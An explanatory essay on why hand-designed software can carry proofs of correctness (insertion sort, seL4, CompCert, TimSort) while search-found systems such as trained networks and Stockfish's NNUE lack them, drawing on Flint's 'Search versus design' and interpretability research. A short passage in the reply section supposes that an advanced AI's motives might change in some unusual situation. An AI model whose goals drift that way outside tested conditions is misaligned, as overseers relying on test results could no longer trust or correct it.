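# Guarantees in hand-designed AI systems and in systems found by optimisation

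## Building a system by hand and finding one by search

Engineers can build a system by hand or find one by search. To build a *hand-designed system*, they work out how to do the task themselves and choose each part for stated reasons about how the parts work together. Most of the software in banks and aircraft was built this way. To find a *search-found system*, they define a good result as a score that a computer can calculate, then let a procedure try out or adjust programs until one scores well. This is how language models, image classifiers and most of what people now call AI were made. Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* sets out this contrast.

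Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* (2021), explains the difference with tic-tac-toe. A programmer who plays well can write instructions, such as starting in the top left corner when moving first, or taking the middle when moving second if it is free. A programmer who plays badly can instead write a template for a program that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. The programmer then generates the possible ways of filling in the template, plays the resulting strategies against one another and keeps the one that wins most often. This doesn't require learning how to win, but Cotra lists four things it does require: a space of candidate programs, a set of examples to try them on (here, the games), a way of scoring each attempt, and a procedure for getting through the candidates. The examples and the score together make up the *optimisation target*,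 the thing the search improves.

Trying every candidate is rarely practical, so modern AI relies on a shortcut called gradient descent. The candidate program is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A neural network is a formula that takes weighted sums of its inputs, commonly sets negative results to zero, and repeats this layer after layer. Its parameters are mostly the *weights* in those sums. A second formula, the *loss*, measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the slopes and repeats. Take a model with one parameter, y = ax, and one example in which x is 2 and y is 6. If a starts at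 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16 and its slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, a rises to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes a to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring a closer to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once, usually with slopes calculated on a small random batch of examples (hence the full name, stochastic gradient descent). Nobody records why a given weight has its value, beyond the fact that the loss went down.

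### How much people hand over

Hardly any system is built entirely by hand or found entirely by search, because people can leave more or fewer of the decisions to the machine. When they leave only a few, a person writes the whole program and lets the machine set some of its constants. Game programs have many such constants, and *Universal Parameter Optimisation in Games Based on SPSA* describes tuning them by hand as rather difficult. SPSA, or simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, follows a slope without a formula for it. It nudges all the constants at once, each up or down at random, compares the result with that of the opposite nudge, and shifts the constants towards whichever version did better. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023) records a change to the chess engine Stockfish that took the values of four constants from a run that had tuned seven this way.

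Holger Hoos's *Programming by Optimization* (2012) proposes leaving more of the design decisions to an optimiser. Programmers usually think of several ways to do a subtask, pick one on intuition and drop the others. Hoos advises keeping them all, exposing the choice as a parameter, and letting an optimiser find the combination that runs best on typical inputs. The idea grew out of SPEAR, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. Its main designer, Domagoj Babić, wanted it to run fast on formulas that came from checking software, but had trouble finding good settings by hand. An automatic configurator did so much better that he exposed more choices as parameters, including mechanisms he had tried and abandoned. The final version had 26 parameters and about 8 × 10¹⁷ configurations. The configuration found automatically ran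 more than 500 times faster on the software-checking formulas than Babić's own default, and it used components that had looked useless in manual trials. On CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package from IBM, Hoos's group searched over 76 parameters and got speedups of up to 50-fold.

Hoos requires the alternatives to be semantically equivalent, so whichever ones the optimiser picks, the program does the same job correctly and only its performance changes. If every alternative is correct and the alternatives do not interfere with one another, no search over them can break the program. Ensuring the second condition takes some work because, as Hoos concedes, an error might appear only in a particular combination of choices, and there are far too many combinations to test. Hoos recommends the ordinary good practice of isolating each component's code and data and testing the components separately,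 so that the work grows with the number of alternatives and not with the number of combinations. None of this guarantees speed, since a program tuned on a narrow set of inputs may be slow on others.

When a neural network is trained, the search determines nearly everything inside the program. Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017) says that people still supply a goal, usually in the form of a data set, and an architecture, the rough skeleton whose weights the search fills in. Unlike configurations of SPEAR in Hoos's setting, which should agree on every formula they both solve, different settings of a network's weights generally give different functions, and the purpose of the search is to find a good one. Karpathy expected users in many fields to face a choice between a model with 90 per cent accuracy that they understand and one with 99 per cent that they don't.

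Karpathy thinks the network has one advantage over most hand-written code. A pass through a typical network takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations and a fixed amount of memory, so an accidental infinite loop is next to impossible. That assurance comes from the architecture, so it holds for whatever weights the training returns.

Karpathy remarked that researchers in image recognition no longer trusted themselves to hand-code architectures and had begun searching over those as well. Search can also produce ordinary algorithms. Hoos cites work by Li, Garzarán and Padua that automatically created hybrid sorting routines faster than those in several widely used libraries. Sorting is an easy case because anyone can state exactly what a correctly sorted list is.

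### The chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers that plays better than any human. Between 2020 and 2024, its developers replaced one of its central hand-designed parts with a trained one, measuring the effect at each step.

The engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies using alpha-beta search, a hand-written method that skips lines which cannot affect the choice. (Here "search" means looking through chess moves, not looking for a program.) Where the engine stops looking ahead, it needs an evaluation, a number for how good the position is. Until 2020 that number came from what the developers call the classical evaluation, a function of chess concepts such as king safety. Experts wrote this function by hand and then tuned it using test games.

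On 6 August 2020 Stockfish added a neural network of a type called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which came from shogi. Its developers had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two test matches against the classical version. The new version gained 92.8 points of Elo, the standard chess rating scale, over 60,000 fast games, and 89.5 points over 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads, each with a margin of about 2 points either way. In the first match it won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63 per cent of the points.

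Stockfish 12 was the first release to use the network by default. The Chessprogramming wiki lists its release date as 2 September 2020. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reported an estimated gain of 130 Elo points over version 11, which includes the effect of other improvements to the engine.

The engine kept the hand-written evaluation for three more years, but only for positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. The developers then deleted it, removing about a quarter of the engine's code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that this weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo, with losses of 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 points in three matches of 100,000 games each. The project's wiki, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, rates the old evaluation about 250 points below the network and dates the deletion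 to August 2023. July is more likely, since users in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) were already discussing the missing option on 14 July. Version 16 had come out on 30 June, so the first release without the hand-written evaluation was 16.1, on 24 February 2024, as Stockfish's release announcement confirms.

People still design much of the engine. They write in the rules of chess and the method of looking ahead, and they choose the network's architecture, inputs and training recipe. Version 18, from 2026, added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish's release notes credit a large community effort for them. Version 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, dropped some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Version 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions,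 all of which, according to Stockfish's notes, were rescored with a network from another engine, Leela. The scores that Stockfish's network learns from therefore now come from a system that was also found by search.

The hand-written evaluation never had a guarantee that its numbers were right, so the developers did not trade one for strength when they switched to a network. Every position is a win, draw or loss under perfect play, but for most positions nobody can compute which. The developers judged the hand-written evaluation by test games, and they judge new networks in the same way. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to put a new network through statistical match tests at short and long time limits. With the switch, however, the developers lost the ability to read a term in the evaluation and see which chess idea it stood for.

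The requirement to play only legal moves is different because it can be stated exactly. Hand-written code enforces it both before and after the change, since the network scores positions and does not generate moves. Hand-written code for the rules can still contain faults. Version 18 also fixed a rare one involving threefold repetition, en passant captures and pins, even though the engine had been publicly tested for years.

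### Three kinds of assurance

Someone who calls a system reliable may have in mind a proof, test results, or an argument about how the system is built. These support quite different claims.

A proof covers every input in a stated range. It needs a *specification*, a written statement of required behaviour precise enough to check the system against. For a tic-tac-toe player, the specification could be "never lose". A computer could prove this by brute force, following the strategy through every possible reply, because the game has only a few thousand reachable positions. The check is the same whether a person wrote the strategy or a search found it. Larger systems call for *formal verification*, mathematical proof in which a computer usually checks the steps. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes serious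 difficulties in scaling formal verification and in applying it to properties that have no mathematical form. "There is a pedestrian in this picture" would be an example of such a property.

Engineers often infer how a whole system will behave from how its components connect and how each one behaves within certain limits. Hoos argues in this way that the optimiser cannot make a program's answers wrong. Such an argument is only as good as the knowledge of the parts, and it fails if they affect each other in some way that the design does not show. It becomes a guarantee when someone states the assumptions and proves that the behaviour of the whole follows from that of the parts, as people have done for some programs. The argument is hard to begin for a trained network, because a single weight has no specified function from which to reason.

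A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on the failure rate that someone infers from tests. Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other tests, and that it passes all n of them. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise, so take as the bound the value of p at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

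(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a system passes three thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level describes the testing method, in that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty.

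If a system passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, apply the rule to a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have taken without a serious reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent. The old agent's known rate is 0.15 per cent, so this record is far from showing that the new agent is as safe. That would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction. Bounding a failure rate at one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

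Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores existing knowledge. If we start by believing that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the same 167 patients bring the 95 per cent limit down to 0.11 per cent. The objection is fair for contrast agents, but most of the improvement comes from the starting belief, and it is less clear what would support a comparable belief about a trained network when no closely similar system is in service.

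The rule also assumes that the cases met in use resemble the tested ones. If they differ (*distribution shift*), the bound no longer applies. The rule further assumes that nobody picked the system for passing those same tests, an assumption that search can easily break. If ten thousand candidates all fail at a rate of 6/n, twice the supposed limit, each has about a 0.25 per cent chance of passing every test. About 25 of them will therefore pass by luck, and a search that keeps whatever passes will return one of them. The bound is valid only for tests that played no part in the search.

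Alur and colleagues write that today's complex AI models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions. One explanation is that the guarantees provided by hand design are inevitably lost when a system is found by search. Another is that a guarantee always needs a specification and an argument someone can check, and nobody has yet supplied either for these systems. Which explanation is right, and for which systems?

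## Where the guarantees of hand-written systems come from and where they stop

Sorting is easy to specify, and a sorting program can be short enough to prove correct in a few paragraphs. Insertion sort works the way many people arrange a hand of cards. Starting with the second item, it takes each item in turn and keeps swapping it with its left neighbour while that neighbour is larger. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 becomes 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 4, 5.

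### A proof that insertion sort works

The whole specification consists of two requirements. The output must be in order, meaning that no item is larger than the one after it, and it must be a rearrangement of the input, with each value appearing as many times as before.

The program goes through one round for each item after the first. The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round, because a list can have any length and so the proof cannot cover the rounds one by one. Here the invariant is that before the program deals with item k, the first k − 1 items are in order and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input.

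When the program starts, k is 2. A single item is always in order and nothing has moved yet, so the invariant holds.

Now suppose the invariant holds before the round for item k. The round only swaps items, so the list remains a rearrangement of the input. Every item the moving one passes is larger than it, and the passed items keep their order. The moving item stops when it reaches the front or meets a neighbour that is no larger. In the second case, nothing further left is larger either, because those items were already in order. The first k items are therefore in order, which is what the invariant requires before the next round.

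The program also has to stop. Item k can move left at most k − 1 times, so a list of n items takes at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps. After the last round the invariant covers all n items, and it then amounts to the specification. (A list with no items or one item needs no rounds and is in order already.)

Suppose someone forgets the clause requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would then meet the specification, since an empty list has no items out of order. This program would be useless, but the proof that it meets the specification would be valid. A computer checking the proof would accept it, because it compares the program with the written specification and has no other information about what the specification's author wanted.

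### Joining proofs together

People break larger proofs into proofs about individual parts of a program. These usually use *Hoare triples*, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. The triple {P} A {Q} means that if statement P (the precondition) is true when program A starts, then statement Q (the postcondition) is true when A finishes. Proofs of {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together prove {P} A; B {R}, where A; B means running A and then B.

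A program might sort each half of a list with insertion sort and then merge the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. Merging works only if both halves are in order, which the proof above establishes, so the merge can be proved correct without looking at the code of insertion sort. A programmer could later swap in a faster routine that meets the same specification, and the rest of the proof would still hold. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach for Java's standard sorting routine. When one piece of code calls another, the proof tool checks that the called code's precondition holds and then assumes its postcondition, without going through the called code again.

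This saves the most work when no part changes another part's data. If several parts can change the same data, anyone proving a property of that data has to show that every one of those parts preserves it.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel, the core of an operating system, has full control of the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proved that the C code of a small general-purpose kernel always behaves as its specification requires. So long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and malformed requests cannot subvert it.

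Their specification describes the effect of each request to the kernel but not how the kernel produces it. The team proved that a detailed design, including its data structures, matches this specification, and then that the C code matches the design. A computer checked every step. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years.

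Most of the proof effort went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, many about data that different parts of the kernel share, and had to show that every operation preserves them. The effort needed for later changes shows how much this sharing matters. One new request, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change introduced single-use permissions for replying to a message. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but the kernel now created and deleted permissions in places where the old proof had assumed it did not. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

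Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design or places that someone had forgotten to update, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The team had found the deeper mistakes earlier, when it compared the detailed design with the specification.

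The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code, boot code and cache management were all correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removes the need to trust the compiler for some configurations. The seL4 project says that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification, while the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The project is reporting on its own product, but the comparison is still useful because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel and have been in use together.

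In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein proposed using seL4 to get assurance about systems of around a million lines without verifying every line. The kernel can keep components apart, so if a safety claim depends on only a few of them, a proof about those few and the kernel can be enough.

### The CompCert compiler and random testing

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program behave incorrectly. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the program does. The proof covers most of the compiler.

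Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one correct result. That result is hard to know in advance, so they ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler gave a different result from the rest, it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, both very widely used. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

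Csmith also found bugs in CompCert. Six of them produced wrong code without warning, and all six were in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. One made the program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two other bugs arose because the processor description used for the proof omitted the size limit on a number in an instruction. The limit was left out on the assumption that a later tool would reject anything too large, which it did. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, although it had found such bugs in the middle part of every other compiler tested. After the developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in six years of processor time.

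Six years of testing is evidence only about programs like those Csmith generated, which at the time had no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers. Still, someone reading the proof's assumptions would have looked for bugs in the places where CompCert had them.

Expert programmers also wrote GCC and LLVM, but these compilers had no proof like CompCert's. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the rules a verifier would need to check had never been written down precisely, if at all. According to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019), developers fix hundreds of bugs in the two compilers every month. Most hand-written software also lacks such a proof, partly because of the work involved. The proof of seL4 took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself, although AI systems that write verified code may change this.

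### TimSort and its broken invariant

The sorting algorithm TimSort shows that a designer's reasons can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002, and Java and Android adopted it. It splits a list into runs, stretches that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a stack, with the newest at the end. Each length is supposed to be greater than the next one, and greater than the next two added together. Under this rule, lengths grow quickly from the newest run to the oldest, so even a huge list should leave only a few runs waiting. Java's developers relied on the rule when they set aside 40 places in the stack for the longest lists.

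After adding a run, TimSort merged runs until the last three lengths obeyed the rule. De Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that this was enough to restore the rule for the whole stack, and found that it was not. Take the lengths

120, 80, 25, 20, 30

where 30 has just arrived. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, TimSort merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves

120, 80, 45, 30.

The last three are now fine, since 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and 45 is greater than 30, so the merging stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, and TimSort never checks that far back. De Gouw and colleagues repeated this pattern to build a list of 67,108,864 items that needs 41 places. Java's sorting routine crashed on this list, which ordinary testing was unlikely to find.

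They suggested checking the last four lengths instead of three, and proved with a computer that the corrected program always finishes without crashing. They did not prove that it sorts, and their specification for the whole routine places no condition on the output, so a routine that did nothing would also meet it.

Python adopted the correction, but Java kept the old program and raised the number of places from 40 to 49. In the discussion of that change, OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015), a reviewer asked, "how do we know this is now 'big enough'?" The new number rested on a worst-case analysis that de Gouw and colleagues had done by hand, which included the claim that two neighbouring lengths could never both break the rule. In *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found an example where two do, and showed that 49 places were too few by building a list that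 needs 50. They also calculated that 86 places are enough for any list Java can hold. The error was in the hand-written argument and did not affect the computer-checked proof of the corrected program. Java's developers have since fixed the fault, according to OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found over more than eight months, in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of data on several computers and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. These rules are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

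None of the bugs was in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Verdi, for example, deleted its old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar assumed that the network delivered every message exactly once, although it used a type of connection that can drop or duplicate messages. In one case, code generated from the verified part ran out of memory, which the proof had not taken into account.

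Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contained code to stop the system from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The specification had the same kind of gap as the one that lets an empty list count as sorted. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the missing requirement part of the property they had set out to prove, though users of such a system might well have expected it.

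These were three research prototypes, so the numbers are a poor guide to how many bugs to expect in other systems. The absence of protocol bugs is more informative, because the researchers were looking for them and found many in reports on mature systems without proofs.

A system can also fail when all its components are working as required. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between such components. Their examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket, though they note that in some such cases a faulty component started the trouble. Proofs about the components help here only if someone has also stated what the whole system must do and proved that this follows from the components' properties.

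### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it meets its specification. His theorem covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

Sorting shows why. Suppose that someone had a program D that could always tell whether a given program sorts correctly. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q. When Q receives a list, it first runs P on x and ignores the result, then sorts the list with insertion sort. If P eventually stops, Q sorts correctly. If P runs forever, Q never gets as far as sorting. So D's verdict on Q would reveal whether P stops on x. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case, because someone could use it to write a program that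 predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite. D therefore cannot exist. The argument works for other properties if a program with the property in question takes the place of insertion sort. (If a program that runs forever already has the property, the argument applies to its opposite.)

Rice's theorem applies to P whether a person wrote it or a search found it, so it does not show a weakness specific to search-found systems.

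The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones, as they did for insertion sort and seL4. A tool can also return "don't know" in hard cases, or check a proof that the programmer supplies. The theorem doesn't apply to some kinds of program. As Karpathy noted, a pass through a typical neural network takes a fixed number of steps. A computer also stores the network's inputs with limited precision, so in principle someone could check a property by trying every input. In practice there are far too many. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms.

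### What the designer contributes

De Gouw and colleagues found the fault in TimSort because its developers had written down what they were relying on. In a comment in the Java code, the developers stated the rule about run lengths and claimed that the merging step restores it. They were wrong, but the verifiers had a definite claim to test, and when the proof failed they could see which step was at fault and how to repair it. People can question other hand-written rules in the same way, such as those in the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, even where nobody has a proof.

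A designer can also make a system easier to reason about. Klein and colleagues ran seL4 with interrupts mostly switched off, so they did not have to consider what might happen between any two steps. They moved device drivers out of the kernel, and kept changing the code during the proof when a different arrangement would simplify it. These choices slowed the system only slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it essential to understand a system in this way when it must fail less than once in a billion uses.

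Writing a program by hand does not guarantee that it will have a structure that people understand. When Java's developers kept the old TimSort and only enlarged the stack, de Gouw and colleagues objected that nobody fully understood why the program worked. They could not say what its correct invariant would be.

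## Why systems found by search arrive without an explanation

A trained network comes with weights and test scores but, unlike TimSort, no written explanation of why it works. In the 2020 essay *Search versus design*, Alex Flint argues that the explanation is missing because of how search works, and that without it people lack good grounds for trusting the result.

### Flint's argument

Flint describes design as a loop of two activities. In *construction*, the designer puts available materials together to get something working. A programmer might write one long function that sends a request to a server and prints the reply, partly to learn how the server behaves. In *factorisation*, the designer rearranges the result into pieces that have short, correct descriptions. For example, a programmer might turn forty lines of code into a function that takes a formula and a starting point and returns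 the input that gives the formula its lowest value, and can then use the function without remembering how the forty lines work.

Flint calls a piece together with such a description an *abstraction layer*. The description must be simple enough for people to think with easily, and accurate enough that someone who relies on it will not be harmed or surprised. Designers shape the piece and the description together, and they reject designs that would work but nobody could describe. On Flint's definition, a system is comprehensible if it is an abstraction layer made of comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of extra machinery joining them. A car is comprehensible in this sense because its owner can drive it without knowing about the engine, and a mechanic can study the engine, and then the engine's parts, in the same way.

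Search also involves construction, but alternates it with evaluation. In gradient descent, evaluation means calculating the loss and its slopes, and construction means adjusting the weights slightly. Neither step uses a description of any part, so the procedure doesn't require parts that anyone could describe. Flint then argues that most possible programs are tangled, and presumably most networks are too, so a procedure that does not select for clarity will almost always return a tangled one. Even if training began with a well-organised network, the next step would probably make it less organised.

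A network that labels pictures as cats or dogs can still be described simply from the outside, but in 2020 nobody could describe its parts in the same way. It could therefore only be checked by *black-box testing*, giving it inputs and looking only at its outputs. Flint considers this adequate for simple things but not for an aircraft, and points out that the US regulator also wants the manufacturer's description of each subsystem.

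The argument from numbers is the weakest step, because gradient descent does not pick networks at random. It follows a slope from a particular starting point, on structured data, and this could favour well-organised networks even if tangled ones are far more numerous. Flint gave no measurements of how often this happens. Researchers need to look inside trained networks to find out whether the step holds.

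### A network that sorts integers

Flint's main example is a network trained to sort lists of integers, a task that makes the search as easy as possible. The trainer knows exactly what a correct answer is, can generate unlimited examples and knows what kinds of input to expect. If the network passes every test, would it be reasonable to use it where a single wrong answer would kill many people?

Flint would be very uncomfortable using tests to guarantee that the network sorts every list correctly. Any set of tests contains a longest list and a largest number, and the network might be given longer lists or larger numbers in use. A statistical bound from the tests would cover only lists like the tested ones. The proof for insertion sort has no such limit, because its invariant holds for item k whatever k is.

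To trust the network, Flint would follow individual integers through its layers and write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces. If this produced an understandable algorithm, Flint could try to verify it. Flint would then be doing the factorisation after the search had finished, on a network that nobody had designed to make it easy.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that someone can trust a sorting program without understanding it if there is a formal proof that it sorts. This is a good objection to Flint's claim that trust depends on understanding, but it applies only where someone can write the specification. The same commenter gave an example where that is hard. Networks can turn pictures of horses into similar pictures of zebras, but nobody has a formal test for success.

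### Replies from other researchers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a system works because of the explanation given for it or because of the evaluation it passed. If researchers write an explanation of a trained network afterwards, the explanation played no part in making the network work. Christiano thought this would remain true even if a search looked for a network and its explanation together, and that the result might be about as bad for safety. Flint answered that an air conditioner does not run because of its manual either, and that the manual's accuracy is what matters. But Flint agreed that searching for pairs would not be adequate, since a procedure that only compares scores cannot be used to distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

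TimSort supports Flint's answer. It sorted almost every list correctly for years even though its developers' account of it was false, so it cannot have worked because the account was true. The account was useful because de Gouw and colleagues could check it. An account's origin matters most when nobody can check the account, because the origin is then the main evidence that it is true.

Rohin Shah objected to the sorting example. Shah would choose the network over a human sorter if the cases in use resembled the several million it had been tested on. Shah argued that people run nuclear reactors and factories without requiring every human action to be correct, and that a system in which one sorting error kills people is badly designed whoever does the sorting. Flint conceded that the example was unrealistic but held that advanced AI would need some properties without exception, possibly including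 that no action should push the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive. Shah replied that an AI system would be unlikely to do that by accident, and that the more realistic danger was that its motives might change in some unusual situation, as a human assistant's might.

Shah is right that many uses can tolerate errors, and for those a statistical bound may be enough. But something else must then catch or contain the errors, and it has to be reliable. In Klein's proposal, the seL4 kernel does this, and its proof supports the claim that a faulty component cannot interfere with the others. Shah's condition that use resembles testing is also a strong one, and it would fail if an unusual situation changed a system's motives.

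Richard Ngo doubted that search produces only tangled systems. Evolution is a search, and living things are modular at many scales. Modules also help, because a search can change one without disrupting the others, so Ngo expected deep learning to produce fairly modular systems. Flint agreed, but said that people also need an account of what each module does. Trees, for example, are modular, but biologists are still working out how they function after centuries of study.

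Another commenter noted that designed objects can be opaque too, and gave the example of Isaac Newton, who would have learned little from a pile of smartphones without documentation or experience of similar devices. Flint replied that Newton could have learned what he needed from the right documents, as engineers do today, and agreed that a badly documented program is hard to understand. Flint claimed that design at its best yields understandable systems and that machine learning does not. The claim about design fits seL4. The claim about machine learning concerned the networks and tools of 2020, and researchers have since tested it.

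### Thompson's circuit

A 1996 experiment shows how far a search can depart from its designer's understanding of the materials. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described using an evolutionary search to find a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. Thompson used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The search generated wirings for a 10 by 10 block of cells, scored each on the physical chip, and bred new candidates from the best. Thompson did not supply a clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step.

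After the search found a circuit that worked, Thompson held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Some cells had no chain of connections to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. They must have influenced the others through some physical effect outside the wiring diagram. The circuit also worked less well on another part of the chip.

Engineers treat each cell as a switch that is on or off and affects only the cells connected to it. This description is an abstraction layer in Flint's sense, and it is accurate for circuits that people design by the usual rules. The search scored only the output, so it could use anything the silicon did, and a proof about the wiring diagram would have missed part of what made the circuit work. Search does not always exploit effects that the usual description leaves out. A trained network normally runs as arithmetic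 on a computer, and the arithmetic fully determines its output apart from rounding and hardware faults. The difficulty with networks is finding a description shorter than the arithmetic.

### Can people read the parts of a network?

The obvious place to look is the *neuron*, a weighted sum in a layer together with the rule applied to it. A neuron *fires* when its output is far from zero. Flint's essay discusses work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced connections in an image classifier and found, for example, a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. They also found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs. The best-known one fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

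The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, provided they rarely interfere with each other. On this view, the way concepts share neurons is mostly arbitrary. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network. Many researchers turned to *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that learn to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The resulting account describes only an approximation of the network.

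Training can also encourage simpler connections from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it, and removed every part of the model that a task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss, and small enough for the team to trace some of them by hand. But sparse models need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and the team had not shown that the method works for large models.

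In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the image classifier and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that both of them had misread the evidence. Cammarata retrained the classifier, InceptionV1, at the same size and on the same data but with later improvements in architecture. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in the original's last layer, but Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Smaller ones used coarser concepts, with a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

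Cammarata counted the positive and negative outputs of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, since the two can have different meanings. In preliminary checks, roughly 90 per cent of these outputs had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they start with one concept and extend to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

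These percentages depend on how someone counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an analyst has to decide whether these are part of the same function. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A determined reader can also find a common theme in almost any collection of texts, so a better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do next.

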